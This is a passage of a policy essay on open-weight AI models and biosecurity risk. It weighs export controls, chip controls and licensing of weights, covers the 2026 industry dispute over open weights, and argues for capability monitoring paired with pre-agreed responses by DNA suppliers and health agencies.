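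Nobody could do the same to Kimi K3. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after weights are public, but only at chokepoints, the places something has to pass through. The published file is not one of them, and American export law generally does not restrict information that is freely available to anyone. A Commerce Department rule of January 2025 followed this principle. It would have required licences for the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but *The Open Weight Paradox* points out that it exempted models whose weights were already published. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025.

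The remaining options apply before a model is released. Controls can cover closed weights while the developer still has them, which gives the company a legal reason to guard them but does not stop a thief. Controls can also cover the chips used for training, and perhaps remote access to those chips. Because training a model takes far more chips than running it, these controls might delay the next open release but would do almost nothing about models already released.

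Even the delay from chip controls is disputed. Lawfare published an argument that the controls are a cautionary tale because the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of tightening. The controls did not stop the gap from narrowing, but they may still have slowed it, and the US government loosened them in January 2026 by reopening sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. A few extra months would help biosecurity planners, but relying on them would be dangerous.

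Export controls also don't address much of this problem, because they govern what leaves a country, and the strongest open models come into the United States from China. In July, Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, thought the administration was certain to put some Chinese technology companies on its Entity List. American suppliers need a licence to sell to listed companies, but a listing would not by itself stop Americans from downloading those companies' models. By late November the administration had still taken no such action over Chinese AI, according to the Hindustan Times. The Chinese government can control the supply of these models in a way the US government can't, because it can decide whether Chinese companies publish their weights.

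A government could instead require a licence to publish weights. In the United States, this would raise constitutional free-speech issues. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends including free-speech protections regardless. These protections would probably slow licensing decisions, although there is no great hurry until the weights are released.

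### The dispute over open weights in 2026

The industry letter mentioned at the start, published on 24 July 2026, warned against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. The signatories argued that such models strengthen competition and may be among the most important paths to safety. Two days earlier, the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies had made a similar case in a letter. They cited a survey in which nearly half of responding founders used open-weight models in their products, and called losing access to foreign ones "a tax on intelligence". Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* quotes both letters and agrees with them.

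Anthropic declined to sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that more capable open-weight models could help people use publicly available information to develop biological weapons, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. If he is right, filtering training data will protect people less as models improve.

Nvidia and Anthropic would both profit from winning this debate, and their arguments mostly address different questions. Cheaper models and more competition are real benefits, but they don't address the risk of a pandemic. Amodei's warning does not establish that an American restriction would reduce that risk. An attacker will use the best open model available. If that model is Chinese, a ban on American ones would not hinder the attacker, but it would give American hospitals and start-ups fewer choices.

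A ban on Chinese models would also face practical problems. The Atlantic Council asks how it would apply to an American company that runs one on its own servers, a version that an American start-up has improved, or a derivative hosted in Europe. Officials would have to trace which model each one was built from, using the imperfect methods described earlier. The Atlantic Council would rather have governments punish harmful conduct. That works for companies that steal technology or break contracts, but much less well for someone planning mass murder, who already faces the most severe penalties.

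The Counterfactual's *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* (2026) takes a position between the two camps. Its author, Sophie, fears that Chinese open models could help terrorists make biological weapons, but she would have the United States adopt most of her proposed measures only if it concluded from standard tests that the risk was unacceptable. She hopes better safeguards will make the measures unnecessary. Her approach is close to NTIA's reasoning and has the same problem with timing, though it does at least require someone to run the tests.

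The administration supports open-weight models for now. A White House official told Reuters on 24 November that it had a "clear and long-standing policy" of strong support for them. The two House chairmen who investigated Chinese models are the leading critics of Chinese open weights in Congress, but they also want more open weights. They want to bar federal agencies and contractors from using Chinese models and to give American developers of open models more computing power.

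### Is monitoring pointless without the power to act?

A sceptic could argue that monitoring is pointless if nobody can recall a model and the government won't restrict the next one, because a warning then only tells officials about a danger they have decided to accept. The way governments handle information they already have gives this view some support. The Counterfactual describes an illegal biological laboratory in Reedley, California, with thousands of vials, some of which may have contained dangerous pathogens. The authorities knew of possible links to Las Vegas in 2023, but they found the second laboratory there only in January 2026, after a separate tip. Apparently, nobody had been responsible for following up on the earlier information.

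Monitoring is useful because restricting models is not the only possible response. DNA suppliers, hosts and health agencies can all act after a release, and what they should do depends on what the model can do. If tests showed that a new open model mainly helped novices choose the right materials, additional money should go to customer checks at suppliers. If it mainly helped experts redesign a virus so that it no longer matched suppliers' lists of dangerous sequences, the money would do more good in disease detection and vaccines than in those lists. Without the tests, a health department would have to guess which defences to fund, or divide its budget evenly between defences that deserve very different amounts.

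Results can also help officials correct a defence based on a mistaken idea of what stops attackers. After reviewing transcripts of the Boston trial, SecureBio and RAND suggested that a lack of hands-on skill was not the only thing holding novices back, according to a summary carried by Homeland Security Newswire. If the models' wrong answers were a large part of the barrier, it could fall as soon as models become more accurate, and officials who were relying on novices' lack of skill would have less time than they thought.

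Monitoring can guide defence only if the organisations that would have to respond have agreed beforehand what they will do. The Department of Homeland Security, or whichever agency is responsible for the risk case, could agree with DNA suppliers which customer checks they would tighten after an alert, and with hosting companies which filters they would switch on. Most of this requires contracts and contact details more than new laws. Congress would probably need to require suppliers to screen orders from every customer, including those without federal funding, and to give legal protection to companies that share warning signs with one another. The agency could rehearse the procedure with a mock alert and measure how long the first supplier takes to change its checks.
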